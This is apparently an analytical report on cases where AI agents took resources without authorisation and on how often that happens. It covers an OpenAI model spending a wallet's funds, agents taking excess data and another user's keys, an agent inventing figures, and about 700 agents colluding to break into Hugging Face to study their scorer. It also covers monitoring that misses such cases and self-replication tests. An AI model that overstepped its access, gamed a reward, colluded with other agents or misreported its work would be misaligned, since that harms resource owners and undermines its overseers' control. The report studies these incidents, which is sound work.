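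OpenAI concluded that the model had acted on its own estimate of the harm instead of getting the wallet owner's consent. The harm was tiny. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* repeats a claim that the model would have taken real ether had it been working on the main Ethereum network. That goes beyond the evidence, because one of the model's stated reasons for using the wallet's currency was that it had no value. Repeating the task with a wallet of real money, whose owner had agreed to the test, could show how much that reason mattered.

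OpenAI found the incident on 25 September, after expanding its monitoring, and disclosed it on 15 October. It has withheld the amount, the wallet's address and the recovery phrase, so outsiders can't easily find the transaction on the public ledger. The owner remains unknown. OpenAI says it has since added safeguards against live internet access in such cases, and its monitoring now covers all traffic and alerts security staff if a model gets online.

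### More access and data than the task required

OpenAI has disclosed other cases in which models used access nobody had given them. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA vulneraron sitios y gastaron fondos* (2026) describes two disclosed alongside the wallet report, and The Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* covers an earlier set. OpenAI also reports a case involving GPT-5.6 Sol during a cyber exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

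| Assigned task | What the agent took or used | Was it needed? | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find hospital-bed statistics for one year | 24 years of data and more than 1,000 account records | Only one year's data was | Reinforcement learning, June 2026 |
| Find five public figures on a research organisation's dashboard | Private tables with 147,451 rows, and 1,489 user records | No | Internal runs, June 2026 |
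| Find earnings figures for a California county | Somebody else's access key | It didn't produce the figures, and the model invented some | Reported in September 2026, setting unspecified |
| Complete AISI's cyber exercise | Accounts with outside services, and an exposed access token | The model used them in trying to finish | Outside evaluation |

None of this access was authorised. OpenAI reported the first three cases from its own records, and AISI judged that the actions in its exercise were unsanctioned.

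In the first two cases, the models took far more data than they had been asked for. These cases look most like hoarding, but the excess may reflect convenience, since downloading a whole table is often easier than selecting five numbers from it. The account records in the hospital case are more worrying, because the model briefly examined them to see whether they would help it guess passwords and gain further access. In the dashboard case, a model kept using its access after researchers had restored the original settings.

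Some agents may break limits because they forget them. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It paused internal use of one model after a series of incidents, then used the failures to design new tests and safety training. Forgetting could explain why an agent goes beyond its assignment late in a long job, but it doesn't explain the wallet case well, because that model considered whether using the money was acceptable.

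### Breaking in to understand the score

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal evaluation meant to test their hacking skills only inside a closed environment. Scientific American reports that Hugging Face found the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but saw no evidence of changes to its public models.

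METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tests.

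The agents gained access and a way to combine their work, which are both resources, but the motive METR describes is not accumulation. Processors and money remain useful for almost any later task, whereas access to information about one scorer is of little use once the evaluation is over. An agent building up resources would more likely have tried to keep the credentials for other purposes or to get computers it could go on using. The attack fits an agent that seeks reward within the episode better than one with a long-term plan. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, told Fortune (2026) that the incident showed no sign of scheming.

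Reinforcement is a more convincing explanation here than in the ROME case, because learning how a scorer works can raise the reward directly. OpenAI traces the behaviour to reinforcement-learning runs in May and June 2026. A penalty on computing time would have done little to prevent the attack, because the agents were seeking information about their score. Developers would have needed to block the agents' access to outside systems and stop rewarding them for studying the scorer instead of doing the task.

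The evidence for this case is better than for the others because METR and Redwood could examine the agents' transcripts. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set in mid-August. Judging a motive from transcripts still requires interpretation, since a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced its choice. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the guardrails in OpenAI's public products would have identified the incident as unsafe.

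### How often agents take things

These incidents show that agents sometimes take resources without permission, but not how often. OpenAI said that its September disclosures were not meant to indicate how often its models misbehave. To calculate a useful rate, a developer would need to count the runs in which the agent could have taken a useful but forbidden resource, then report the share in which it did. Dividing by all runs would make the rate look much lower, because in most of them the agent may have had no reason or opportunity to take anything.

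Anthropic has published one of the few totals. It disclosed that its models had broken into three real companies. According to The Next Web, the disclosures came from an audit of 141,006 evaluation runs. If each break-in came from a single run, the rate would be about one run in 47,000, but several runs may have reached the same company. The rate could also be much higher among runs with a working internet connection. The break-ins happened during security tests, so even an exact rate wouldn't show how often an agent takes computing power or money to finish ordinary work.

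Counts of incidents also depend on what monitoring detects. If a monitor detects one case in five, for example, ten known cases imply about 50 in total. OpenAI found the wallet case three months after it happened, and the hospital and dashboard cases after about two months. The Next Web describes agents that spent two months editing a public German wiki and sharing ways around its restrictions, without OpenAI's monitoring revealing it. The evidence suggests but does not prove that they were OpenAI's agents.

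Tests with no violations need similar care. In the office tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each took no forbidden shortcuts in 168 runs. If a model has no violations in n independent runs, the upper limit on its true violation rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is roughly 3/n, or about 1.8 per cent for 168 runs. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs repeated a small number of tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document it published with the model in February 2026, describes a case in which the model lacked credentials for a task and used a token it knew belonged to another user. A model can therefore pass one set of tests and still use someone else's access in a different situation.

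System cards also report what models can do, which is separate from how often they act without permission. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol as having High capability in cybersecurity, but as below the High threshold for improving AI systems by itself. A model with strong hacking skills may try to hack without permission less often than a weaker model whose attempts fail.

### Could an agent obtain its own compute?

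AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks they would need to do to copy themselves and keep the copies running. These included obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights and setting up the model on a new machine. Researchers told the models to attempt these tasks, so the results don't show whether the models would have tried without being asked.

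The models could rent machines from cloud providers, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only about 7 per cent of attempts has an even chance of at least one success in ten, if the attempts are independent. It may be the right measure for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but the success rate on a single attempt is more relevant if the provider closes the account after the first failed identity check.

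AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gave the best models a success rate of about 60 per cent on AISI's self-replication tests, up from about 5 per cent in 2023. AISI had seen no model try to copy itself without instruction. Both findings are now out of date for the most capable models, and the second covers only copying, not other ways of obtaining resources. In a later AISI cyber exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services on its own initiative. It was trying to complete the exercise, not to copy itself, and its attempt to use one of those services failed.
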